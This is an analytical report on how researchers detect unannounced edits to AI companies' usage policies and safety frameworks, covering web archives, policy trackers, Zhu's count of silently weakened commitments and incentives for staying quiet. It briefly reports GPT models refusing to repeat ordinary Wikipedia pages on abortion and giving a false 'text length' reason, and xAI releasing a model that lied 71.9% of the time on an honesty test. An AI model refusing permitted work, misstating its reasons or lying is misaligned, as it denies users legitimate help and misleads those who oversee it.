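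The archive probably has some record even of a page that nobody thought to monitor, but its captures are irregular. A company's home page may have several in one day, while a PDF deep in the site may have only a few in a year.

Open Terms Archive covers much less of the web but checks it regularly. For each document, a contributor specifies the address and marks which part of the page contains the terms. The software fetches the page, keeps the original file, extracts the marked text and records a new version whenever that text differs from the last one. Anyone can read the version history. Contributors can also publish memos, which are short explanations of what a significant change means for users.

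The project has had two collections devoted to generative AI:

| | First collection | Current collection |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking period | 26 September 2023 to 1 December 2025 | Since 11 November 2025 |
| Services | 48 | 12 |
| Documents | 141 | 56 |
| Schedule | Twice a day | Twice a day |
| Server | London | Bremen |
| Jurisdictions | European Union and China | European Union |

The law school clinic at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, created the first collection for research on how AI services responded to draft laws. Open Terms Archive volunteers took it over when the research ended. The current collection provides data to a lab at the University of Bremen that keeps a long-term archive of platform policies. This collection tracks nearly five documents per service, compared with about three in the first, but covers only a quarter as many services. Smaller AI companies may therefore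 have had no regular tracking of this kind since December 2025.

Automatic tracking also needs maintenance. If a company redesigns its site, the software may no longer find the marked text. One of the project's volunteer jobs is to "restore failing terms".

### Watchtower

The Midas Project, which reported the missing entry on Anthropic's hub, runs a dashboard called Watchtower. Zhu describes it as a log of edits to AI companies' policies, including edits the companies did not announce. A diff can't show whether companies are following their policies, but Gallagher explains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project's staff also investigate this.

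In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Comparing versions of the framework from that week would have shown no change in the text.

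Another case shows how much interpretation this work can involve. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a set of visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher thought this suggested that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible, but the evidence is mainly the timing.

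The Midas Project, which runs Watchtower, campaigns for stronger rules, and Zhu points out that it does not report how reliably Watchtower classifies changes. Watchtower is a good source of leads, but readers should confirm them in the documents themselves. Zhu took candidate versions from trackers when assembling a collection of safety frameworks, but never relied on a tracker alone.

### Dating an edit

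Suppose a company's usage policy bans covert surveillance, and the ban later disappears. An archive has three captures of the page, with invented dates:

| Capture | Does the page contain the ban? |
|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:00 | Yes |
| 17 March, 08:00 | Yes |
| 24 March, 14:00 | No |

The capture of 3 March has the ban and the capture of 24 March does not, so the company removed it within a period of just over 21 days. The capture of 17 March still has the ban, which narrows the period to just over seven days.

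In general, the edit falls between the last capture with the old wording and the first with the new. The Sunlight Foundation used this method to establish that a US government page had changed between 22 January and 18 March 2018, a period of 55 days (*Three attacks on public information highlighted in Gov404*, 2019). Regular captures limit the uncertainty to the gap between them, so two evenly spaced checks a day can date an edit to within twelve hours.

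These captures, like the half-yearly copies of Anthropic's hub, would miss an edit that the company made and reversed between two captures, so the company could have removed and restored the ban before removing it for good. If an edit stays up for less time than the gap between checks, the chance of catching it is the time it stays up divided by that gap. Checks every twelve hours therefore have a one-in-four chance of catching an edit that lasts three hours.

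Captures also show only when the text changed. The company in the example may have decided in January to sell surveillance tools, signed a customer in February and asked its lawyers to revise the policy in March. OpenAI was already working with a Pentagon agency before it deleted its ban on military use, so dating its change of mind from the edit would put it at least several months too late. The text can also change before the rule does, as when OpenAI posted a new usage policy in October 2026 that took effect thirty days later. To date a decision, outsiders need contracts, emails, court records or testimony from people who took part.

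A "last updated" line on the page can narrow the period further, but it may be out of date, as it was on one copy of Anthropic's hub.

### Two histories rebuilt from captures

Researchers have used archived pages to reconstruct years of policy changes across the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies that tell security researchers how to report flaws in a company's products and whether they will be paid. Of 264 AI vendors, 96 had no reporting mechanism, and 48 had policies that explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods then looked for all earlier versions of those 48 vendors' policies.

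Researchers combined two sources, the Internet Archive and the changelogs kept by bounty platforms, which are websites that manage vulnerability reports for many companies. They used a script to compare successive versions of each policy and pick out the sections that had changed. They then searched for AI-related terms, read the results and identified 205 changes, an average of about four per vendor. The platforms' changelogs are especially useful because a third party maintains them.

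Piao and colleagues had no archived pages for two of the 48 vendors, so they used those vendors' public announcements to estimate when their policies had first covered AI flaws and what had changed since. This was reasonable for a study of policy trends, but it would not work for finding silent edits, which are by definition unannounced.

Tao, Pan and colleagues did similar work on privacy policies in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025). They collected 74 versions from nine AI companies, along with supplementary documents from these and other providers, and extracted 3,463 edits. OpenAI accounted for 22 of the versions, from between February 2021 and June 2025. They left out the general privacy policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI.

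OpenAI had moved its privacy policy to a new address, so searching only for captures of the current address would have missed older versions. Tao and colleagues found the earlier address through the Wayback Machine's map of the whole site. They then downloaded the captures automatically, retrying failed downloads up to three times, and discarded files that did not contain a valid page. Many captures were identical, so they kept only the first copy of each version. They removed footers and similar material before comparing the text.

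An ordinary diff works badly when a company rewrites whole paragraphs, because it may show one large deletion beside one large insertion. Tao and colleagues matched individual sentences instead:

1. Ignore every sentence that is identical in both versions.
2. Pair each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one that has not already been paired.
3. If the similarity score is above 0.5, record a modification. Otherwise, record a deletion.
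4. Record any new sentences left over as additions.

The score measures how alike two sentences look. A standard programming tool calculates it by doubling the number of matching characters and dividing by the total number in both sentences. An invented example is "We will not use your data to train our models." Deleting "not" reverses its meaning, but the two versions, 46 and 42 characters long, share 42 characters, so the score is 84/88, or about 0.95. The method would correctly record a modification, but a reader who skipped edits with high scores would miss it. In this study, two researchers categorized every edit by hand and agreed 92.8% of the time.

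A comparison that ignores identical sentences can miss a weakened promise. If a company moves a sentence unchanged from a section of commitments to a section of aspirations, the sentence no longer binds the company, but the comparison records no edit. To detect the change, a tracker would have to compare each sentence's position as well as its wording.

### Why a capture can mislead

Each method relies on accurate captures of the page, but captures can be inaccurate for several reasons. Many sites send the browser a nearly empty page and a script that fetches the text. If a crawler doesn't run the script, it stores the page without the policy. Sections that open only when a visitor clicks can also be missing. A sentence's absence from one capture is therefore weak evidence of deletion unless the surrounding text is present in that capture, and preferably in later ones too.

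A company can replace a PDF without changing its name or address. Zhu found nine cases in which AI developers had put altered text at the same address or under the same version label without marking it as a new version, so two people could each download "version 2" and get different documents. To detect such replacements, Zhu calculated each file's hash, a short string that a program derives from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different hash. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but different hashes don't prove that the wording has changed, since the company may have saved the same text again.

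Some old versions are gone. Zhu could not retrieve three known versions of safety frameworks. Anthropic withdrew the three earlier texts of its Frontier Compliance Framework from the portal that hosts it. The current text has a changelog describing all four versions, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but have no older text to check that against.

A page can also differ by country. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, which Tao and colleagues collected alongside the main one. When LinkedIn extended its AI training in 2025, European members got terms that Americans did not. A crawler in Bremen may receive a page written for Germans, and anyone who compares it with a capture made in California could mistake a difference between countries for an edit. Anyone who checks only the European page could also miss an edit made only to the American one.

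Redirects can hide a removal or make a page that has only moved look as if it was removed. In May 2026, a US government announcement about agreements to test AI models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the page's address first returned an error message and then a redirect. An archived copy preserved the text of the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

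Website owners can also block archives. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that more than 340 local news sites in the United States limit the Internet Archive's access. Many publishers fear that AI companies will use the archive to collect their articles as training data. The Guardian, The New York Times and Reddit have similar restrictions, which Wayback Machine director Mark Graham responded to in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026).

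These are news and discussion sites, not AI companies' policy pages, but their loss still matters because researchers use them to trace notices that companies sent by email. Some AI vendors prohibit automated crawling of their own sites, so Piao and colleagues had to copy those policies by hand.

### Tampering and display errors

A web archive stores a page's main text, images, style sheets and scripts as separate files, sometimes captured weeks or months apart, and the reader's browser combines them. An old page can therefore appear with a newer logo, or with a notice that was not there on the date in the timestamp. A script in the old page may also fetch material from the live web. If the script points to an address that the archive never saved, whoever controls that address today could change what readers see without altering the archive's files.

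The best way to check a short passage in a policy is usually to read the stored file instead of the displayed page, since the words are often in the main file. A capture from a second archive helps, as do screenshots that several people took independently. A single screenshot is much weaker evidence, because anyone can edit the text in a browser before taking one.

American courts generally want someone to explain how a capture was made before they rely on it. The party using it can call an Internet Archive employee to testify or submit a sworn statement that describes how the archive works and confirms that the printout matches its records. A federal appeals court accepted such testimony in United States v. Gasperini (2018). Federal rules also allow a written certificate to replace a witness for records that an electronic process produces reliably.

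Some judges have gone further and treated captures as beyond reasonable dispute. In Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring (2022), another appeals court ruled that a trial judge should not have done this with the archived terms of an online auction. Authentication helps to show that a page had certain words on a certain date, but a court would need other evidence to find that a company meant to hide the change.

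### Policy changes that no page records

A company can change what its models will do without editing any public document. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that looks for such changes by recording which requests language models refuse. It works much like a page tracker, but repeatedly captures a model's answers instead of a web page.

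The researchers chose 421 social and political topics and collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages about them. Every two weeks, their system prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text of each page. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, such as "I can't repeat", or a particular error message. The system also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate program that flags harmful text. The researchers used a fixed version of each page so that later Wikipedia edits could not affect the results.

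The system detected a change that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI said GPT-5 would refuse less often, and it refused 1.2% of the requests, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. This match gives some reason to trust the system's detection of unannounced changes.

In one of these, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the rise amounts to at most four more refusals. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no similar rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been testing a policy on one model or adjusting its models at different rates.

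In the second case, GPT-5 began refusing two pages in early September, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which raised its refusal rate for the abortion category from zero to 20%. Its responses described the text as including "potentially dangerous procedural details". About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the category reached 30%.

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the researchers repeated four requests to GPT-4.1 a hundred times each:

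| Wikipedia page | Result of 100 requests |
|---|---|
| "Abortion" | 88 explicit refusals; the other answers also failed to repeat the text |
| "History of abortion" | 100 refusals |
| "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before | 75 refusals |
| "Skilled worker", an unrelated page used for comparison | No refusals |

These results make it very unlikely that the September refusals were due to chance. They also show the danger of asking only once, because on a single try GPT-4.1 would have repeated "Anti-abortion movements" about a quarter of the time. Dai and colleagues didn't have a hundred repetitions from August, so it is harder to say how much the rate rose, but they reasonably concluded that it probably did.

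The models' explanations for refusing are little help in identifying a policy. Nearly 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. It gave that reason for not repeating a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer articles in more than 380 other cases.

OpenAI announced no change to its rules on abortion at the time. Texas legislators were debating a bill against abortion pills that passed on 3 September, but Dai and colleagues write that they can only speculate about a connection. OpenAI may have tightened its rules deliberately, or it may have caused the refusals by accident when it updated a model or filter for an unrelated reason. Finding out would require asking OpenAI or obtaining its internal records.

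## How often do companies weaken safety frameworks without saying so?

Archived copies can prove that a company removed a particular promise, but they don't show how often this happens, because the well-known cases are the ones somebody noticed. To calculate a rate, a researcher has to list every change in a set of documents, including routine ones, and compare each with what the company published at the time. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, did this for safety frameworks in September 2026.

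When companies gave some account of a revision to their safety framework, they left out a third of the changes that weakened it. They mentioned another 37% too vaguely for a reader to learn what had become weaker, and clearly announced the remaining 30%. These figures come from just eight revisions and depend heavily on judgement.

### What Zhu compared

Of the twelve developers with a safety framework, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have each published only one labelled version, so there was nothing to compare. The other seven have made nineteen revisions in total. Anthropic has published nine versions, xAI five, Google DeepMind four, and OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver two each.

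For each revision, Zhu looked for the company's own account of what had changed. Companies published a redline for five revisions, an itemised list for six and a prose description for four. xAI published no account of the remaining four. Zhu did not count comments that employees made in a personal capacity, such as Holden Karnofsky's essay on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

Zhu traced twelve of the nineteen revisions in full for the main results. Five of the others have redlines, which mark every change and so leave nothing silent by definition. The last two were version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. The tracing had four steps:

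1. List every commitment in the old version, meaning any statement that binds the company to a practice, however loosely.
2. Find the passage on the same subject in the new version, even if the company has moved or reworded it.
3. Record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document or to a list of recommendations. Then look for new commitments.
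4. For each material change, decide whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

Zhu coded a change as announced if the answer to the last question was yes, partially announced if the account only pointed towards the change, and silent otherwise. When a company strengthened one part of a commitment and weakened another, Zhu coded the whole change as a weakening.

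### From "will" to "may"

For example, Google DeepMind said in version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, that a safety case (a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable) "will be updated" through adversarial testing and revisions to its threat models. In version 3.0, published that September, the company wrote instead that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

Both passages cover the same practice, so they count as one commitment. Zhu ranks obligations on a four-step scale. "Must", "will" and plain descriptions of current practice are at the top, followed by "intend" or "aim", then "may" or "consider", and finally "recommend". Google DeepMind's wording fell from the top step to the third, so the change counts as material and as a weakening. Zhu found that the company's blog post about version 3.0 did not clearly announce any of the revision's 17 weakenings,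 including this one.

Under the old wording, outsiders could have accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise if it never updated a safety case. Since the change, it only has to say that no update was necessary, though it may still update its safety cases just as often.

The same revision includes a partially announced change. In version 2.0, one threshold covered models that could speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". The blog post said the company had "sharpened" its definitions, so readers knew that the thresholds had changed but not that this one no longer included numbers. The old threshold also applied if a model "can or has been used" to accelerate development, while the new one applies only if it "has been used" that way. Zhu quotes both wordings but does not discuss this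 difference. A model that could speed up development but that nobody had yet used to do so would have met the old wording but not the new.

Meta was clear about one weakening of its framework, writing in its 2026 changelog that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft was vaguer when it changed how often it would discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve. It described this in its changelog as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers could not tell whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.

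### The results by company

The eight revisions with an account contain 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of them (36%), partially announced 134 (34%) and did not mention 118 (30%). Zhu's headline figure of 64% combines the last two groups. Only the unmentioned changes are silent edits in the ordinary sense, because companies at least pointed to the partially announced ones.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakenings | Announced | Partially announced | Unmentioned |
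|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
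| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 88 |

Among the companies that published an account of their changes, Microsoft left out the largest share, 13 of 21. Meta also left out many, but most of its changes were new commitments and only 11 were weakenings, so a high rate of omission doesn't always mean that a company is hiding bad news. Google DeepMind left out a much smaller share in version 3.1 than in version 3.0, which suggests that the rate depends on how a company handles each revision as well as on the company.

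xAI's changes fall outside the 64% and 30% figures because it published no accounts to check. Including them raises the number of unmentioned weakenings to 104 out of 230, or 45%. One of these affected xAI's numerical limit on lying in the MASK test, which the company replaced in June 2026 with general criteria for acceptable risk.

Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them. This share doesn't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because companies also added 173 commitments and Zhu counted each change once, whatever its importance.

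Longer accounts of revisions were not noticeably more complete. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, at about 14,000 words, omitted 27 changes, while Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 omitted three. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit fewer changes, but eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern. Itemised lists were slightly more complete than prose, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

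Redlines are the most complete form of disclosure. Zhu checked one, Anthropic's redline for version 3.1, and found that it marked all five material changes. Anthropic's two written summaries omitted one of those changes and only partially announced another. However, a redline doesn't show which changes matter.

The counts exclude edits that companies made without issuing a new version. Most of these were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with one that contained two material changes. One deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models it covered, so the framework no longer applied to a model that only equalled the best existing ones.

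### Are weakenings mentioned less often than strengthenings?

Companies were about as likely to omit a strengthening as a weakening. They were much less likely to describe a weakening clearly.

| Type of change | Announced | Partially announced | Unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated (187) | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Strengthened (54) | 48% | 22% | 30% |
| New commitment (151) | 38% | 35% | 27% |

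When companies mentioned a change at all, they stated its direction for 68% of strengthenings but only 45% of weakenings. The typical problem is therefore an accurate but vague notice, such as "we have updated our approach to evaluations", from which readers can learn that a section changed but not that it was weakened.

The evidence for this difference is weaker than Zhu's test suggests. Zhu reports a 2.2% probability of seeing such a gap by chance, but the test treats all 241 changes as independent, even though changes in the same revision share authors and a changelog. Zhu raises this objection to the same test when comparing lists with prose.

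A more cautious method is to count revisions. In seven of the eight, companies were less clear about weakenings than about strengthenings. The exception was Anthropic's first revision. If companies were equally clear about both, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Some of these comparisons also rest on few strengthenings, with only two in OpenAI's revision and four in Anthropic's version 3.0.

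The pattern is probably real, since it also appeared under Zhu's earlier coding of the same documents. But just a few more revisions would be enough to confirm or overturn it.

### How far can the coding be trusted?

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model did the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Zhu tested the results by having the same model repeat the work three times without seeing the earlier answers.

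Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Agreement among the three runs was high on which changes were material (0.92 to 0.94) and what had happened to each commitment (0.90 to 0.91), but lower on whether the company had announced a change (0.76 to 0.80).

They also disagreed with Zhu, coding far more changes as partially announced. Zhu went back over the 249 disputed entries, had fresh copies of the model code them blind, and then reviewed the remaining disagreements. This cut the share of unmentioned changes from 53% to 30%. The headline figure, which combines unmentioned and partially announced changes, fell only from 67% to 64%.

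The finding that companies fail to clearly announce most changes does not depend much on where the coder draws the line, but the 30% figure does depend on how specific a mention must be to count. Zhu judged a phrase such as "the ASL-3 safeguard requirements" specific enough to lead readers to the changes, but not a remark about "refined processes."

Two other Claude models later coded a sample of fifty entries. Their alpha scores on announcements were 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 minimum that Krippendorff recommends for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partially. The models matched Zhu 94% of the time on whether the company had mentioned the change at all.

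Zhu acknowledges that agreement among language models cannot replace a second human coder, and that the person who wrote the rules and held the hypothesis also settled the disputes. All the models came from Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. The results don't look biased in Anthropic's favour, since its version 3.0 is close to the average, but a model from another company would have been a better check.

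The rate also depends on how changes are counted. If one promise spans three sentences and a company weakens all three, that can count as three changes. When Zhu grouped the changes by section instead, companies mentioned none of the changes in 20% of the affected sections and announced none of them clearly in 49%.

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In October 2024 it wrote that if required safeguards were not ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu coded this as a weakening that the changelog did not mention. That reading is debatable but better than the alternative, because the new text let Anthropic try temporary measures first. The alternative is that Anthropic made the pledge more precise, since the 2024 version still promised a pause in training if the company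 could not secure a model against theft. On Zhu's reading, Anthropic weakened its pause commitment without saying so sixteen months before it publicly gave the commitment up.

Nobody has done the same count for other kinds of safety rules, so there is no baseline for judging whether AI companies are unusually bad at describing their revisions.

### How revisions affected xAI's and Google DeepMind's scores

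In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see which scores the revisions lowered.

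| Company | Before | After | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | External red teams would test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted publications | Outside checks on evaluations and safeguards |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement | Escalation and information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | Monitoring would draw on four listed sources | "Post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of safeguards |
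| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils | An "appropriate governance function" | Internal advice and challenge |
| Google DeepMind | No provision on competitors | May consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors | Definition of acceptable risk |

xAI revised its framework between February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its framework between versions 2.0 and 3.0. After the changes, xAI scored 16% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, against a median of 18%. The researchers name the criteria on which scores fell but don't say by how much.

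The lower scores are not independent evidence that either company became less safe. Stelling and colleagues give less credit for "may" than for "will", so a company that replaces "will" with "may" automatically loses points. Zhu's study also used several of their examples to calibrate its coding, so the two studies overlap.

Their list of changes leaves out the improvements. Zhu found that ten changes in the xAI revision strengthened the framework and 17 weakened it, while in Google DeepMind's revision seven strengthened it and 17 weakened it. xAI could also argue that its February document was a draft, and that a company is entitled to promise less in the final version. That is a fair reason to change the text, but it doesn't explain why xAI published no account of the changes.

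Stelling and colleagues say that both companies weakened commitments "without clear justification". They contrast this with Anthropic's version 3.0, which came with extensive public reasoning. Google DeepMind did publish a post about its revision, but the explanation was incomplete.

The researchers also warn that a company's internal practice can differ from its public text. A company might simplify its framework while tightening its procedures, or keep an impressive document that staff ignore. xAI had already departed from its text before revising it. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limitations, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. A month later, xAI published the final version without those thresholds.

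### "Moving the goalposts"

The best-known claim that companies are retreating from their commitments concerns pause pledges. It appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The reviewers used the phrase "moving goalpost", which Axios reported as "moving the goalposts".

The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies completed. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and not all graded every area. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-minus, OpenAI a C-plus, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-minus.

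The claim about pauses rests on less evidence than this process suggests. The Future of Life Institute's summary attributes to "reviewers" the view that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the detailed section attributes those words to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. It also attributes the criticisms of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to one reviewer. The grading sheets mostly describe the current frameworks instead of comparing versions, so the reviewers presumably relied on their own knowledge of the older texts. The sheets were also out of date for xAI, citing its August 2025 framework although the company had published a newer one that December.

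Anthropic fits the description best, since it promised to pause training and then withdrew the promise. The case against OpenAI concerns its clause on rivals' unsafe releases. That clause does weaken the framework, but the institute's own grading sheet still lists a halt to development among OpenAI's responses to the most dangerous models. For Meta, the reviewer may have meant the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which is about releasing models rather than building them.

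The index did not assess whether companies had announced these changes, so it did not support WBUR's use of the word "quietly". Zhu coded the changes at three of the four companies as announced: Anthropic's withdrawal of the pause, OpenAI's clause on rivals and Meta's change to its release rule. Google DeepMind is the most likely exception, at least if it weakened its pledge in version 3.0.

None of the four companies appears to have answered the criticism publicly. Axios printed only one company's reply, from Mistral, a French developer that received the lowest overall grade. Mistral raised a different issue, objecting that the index penalised companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to check the claim against the frameworks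 themselves, where most of it holds up.

### Why there is no rate for usage policies or principles

Zhu studied only safety frameworks, as did Stelling and colleagues, so the 30% and 64% figures don't apply to documents such as OpenAI's usage policies or Google's AI Principles. The index covers a wider range of conduct, but it grades companies' practices and does not count edits.

Revisions to safety frameworks are unusually easy to count because most frameworks are dated files with version numbers, and a company may go a year or more between revisions. A usage policy, by contrast, is normally a web page that the company can change at any time under the same title. To calculate the rate of silent edits to usage policies, researchers would need a nearly complete set of versions and every notice the company sent to customers.

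Researchers would also need to rewrite Zhu's rules, which define a commitment as a statement about what the company itself will do. Most of a usage policy tells customers what they may not do, so OpenAI's deletion of "military and warfare" would not count as a weakened commitment. Researchers would have to decide what counts as weakening a rule for customers, and some cases would be hard. For example, a company that lifts a ban on medical advice has loosened its policy, but it may also have corrected a rule that prevented useful work.

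Companies rarely revise their principles pages. Google kept its list of forbidden applications for almost seven years before deleting it. One revision can reveal a great deal about a company, but it isn't enough to estimate a rate for the industry.

Existing collections of policy edits don't show how often companies leave them unannounced. The Open Terms Archive researchers chose their examples for variety. Tao and colleagues collected enough privacy-policy edits for a meaningful count, but they studied what the edits said, not whether companies had announced them. Someone could extend that work by searching for a notice of each material edit.

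## What does a company gain or lose by keeping quiet?

Zhu found that companies describe changes less clearly when they weaken a policy than when they strengthen one. This may be because announcing a dropped promise will draw some unwelcome attention. If a company says nothing, people may never notice the change, but if they do, the company has to answer both for the change and for hiding it.

### Comparing the expected costs

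Let A be the harm to a company from announcing a change, in lost goodwill, staff time and awkward questions. Let p be the probability that someone detects a silent edit, and E the harm to the company if they do. The expected harm from silence is p × E, so silence does the company less expected harm than an announcement when p × E is less than A, or equivalently when p is less than A/E.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company loses 10 units if it announces a change and 25 if it is caught making the change silently. The 25 includes the same 10 for the change itself and 15 for concealing it. The break-even chance of detection is 10/25, or 40%. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss from silence is 5, half the loss from announcing. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss from silence is 15, and the company would do better to announce. Archives and trackers affect this choice by making detection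 more likely.

The calculation changes if a company has made several silent edits. Suppose it has made five, each with a 20% chance of detection and a loss of 25 units if detected. If each discovery exposes only one edit, the total expected loss is 25 units, compared with 50 for announcing all five. But someone who notices one edit may look for others. If any discovery exposes all five, the chance of exposure is about 67%, and at 25 units per edit the expected loss rises to about 84. Five revelations in one news story would probably do less than five times the damage of one. Silence would still have the smaller expected loss only if the joint exposure did less than about 74 units of damage, or about three times as much as a single one.

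In practice, the chance that a silent change is noticed (p) and the harm to the company from announcing it (A) tend to rise together. Reporters noticed within hours that Google had dropped its pledge on weapons, and within two days that OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use, because both promises were well known and newsworthy. Footnote 6 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework attracted little attention for more than a year. A silent change is therefore most likely to go unnoticed when the promise is obscure, which is also when announcing it would have done the company the least harm.

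This is a model of incentives and doesn't show that any company made the calculation. A company can also benefit from accidentally leaving out a change.

### Why silence should fail in theory

Economists have an argument, known as "unravelling", that a company shouldn't gain by keeping quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. Suppose five companies have each revised a policy, and an informed reader would score the revisions from 1, for a serious weakening, to 5, for a real improvement. Each company can either show its revision truthfully or say nothing.

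1. Readers start by assuming that a silent company's revision is average, a 3. The companies with a 4 and a 5 would do better than that by showing their revisions, so they do.
2. Readers realise that the silent companies must have scores of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. The company with a 3 now gains by speaking up.
3. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the company with a 2 speaks up as well.
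4. Only the company with a 1 is still silent, and readers can tell exactly what its silence means.

According to a World Economic Forum article (2015), governments could get companies to disclose a great deal just by prohibiting lies. The article describes voluntary disclosure as common in many industries but "far from complete".

The argument holds only if disclosure puts little burden on companies, companies can't lie, and readers are sceptical enough to assume the worst. Readers must also know that the company has something to disclose, and with silent edits they usually don't. Most policies stay the same in most months, so hearing nothing is normal. If a company silently weakens a policy in one month out of fifty, a perfectly rational reader who hears nothing this month should put the chance of a silent weakening at only about 2%. Silence becomes suspicious only after someone has compared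 two versions and shown that the policy changed.

A company can also describe a change vaguely instead of disclosing it fully or keeping quiet. OpenAI told readers that it had "clarified" its protections for teenagers. No one has shown that this was untrue, but it was too vague for readers to score the revision.

### Are people sceptical enough?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in the laboratory. In their game, a sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted without knowing what had been withheld. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so unravelling was incomplete. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly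 predicted how much the senders withheld.

The exception for repeated feedback is encouraging in principle, but readers of AI companies' policies seldom get it. They would have to find out repeatedly what a company had kept quiet about, and until recently nobody was keeping track of such cases.

Consumers can be even more forgiving. Sah and Read's *Mind The (Information) Gap* describes six experiments on information that marketers leave out. Participants did not distinguish between deliberate and innocent omissions. Even when they noticed that a marketer had withheld something deliberately, they made generous guesses about what it was. In *Missing product information doesn’t bother consumers as much as it should*, a summary of this research, Sah writes that people may not suspect a seller of hiding anything sinister "unless the nondisclosure is strongly flagged".

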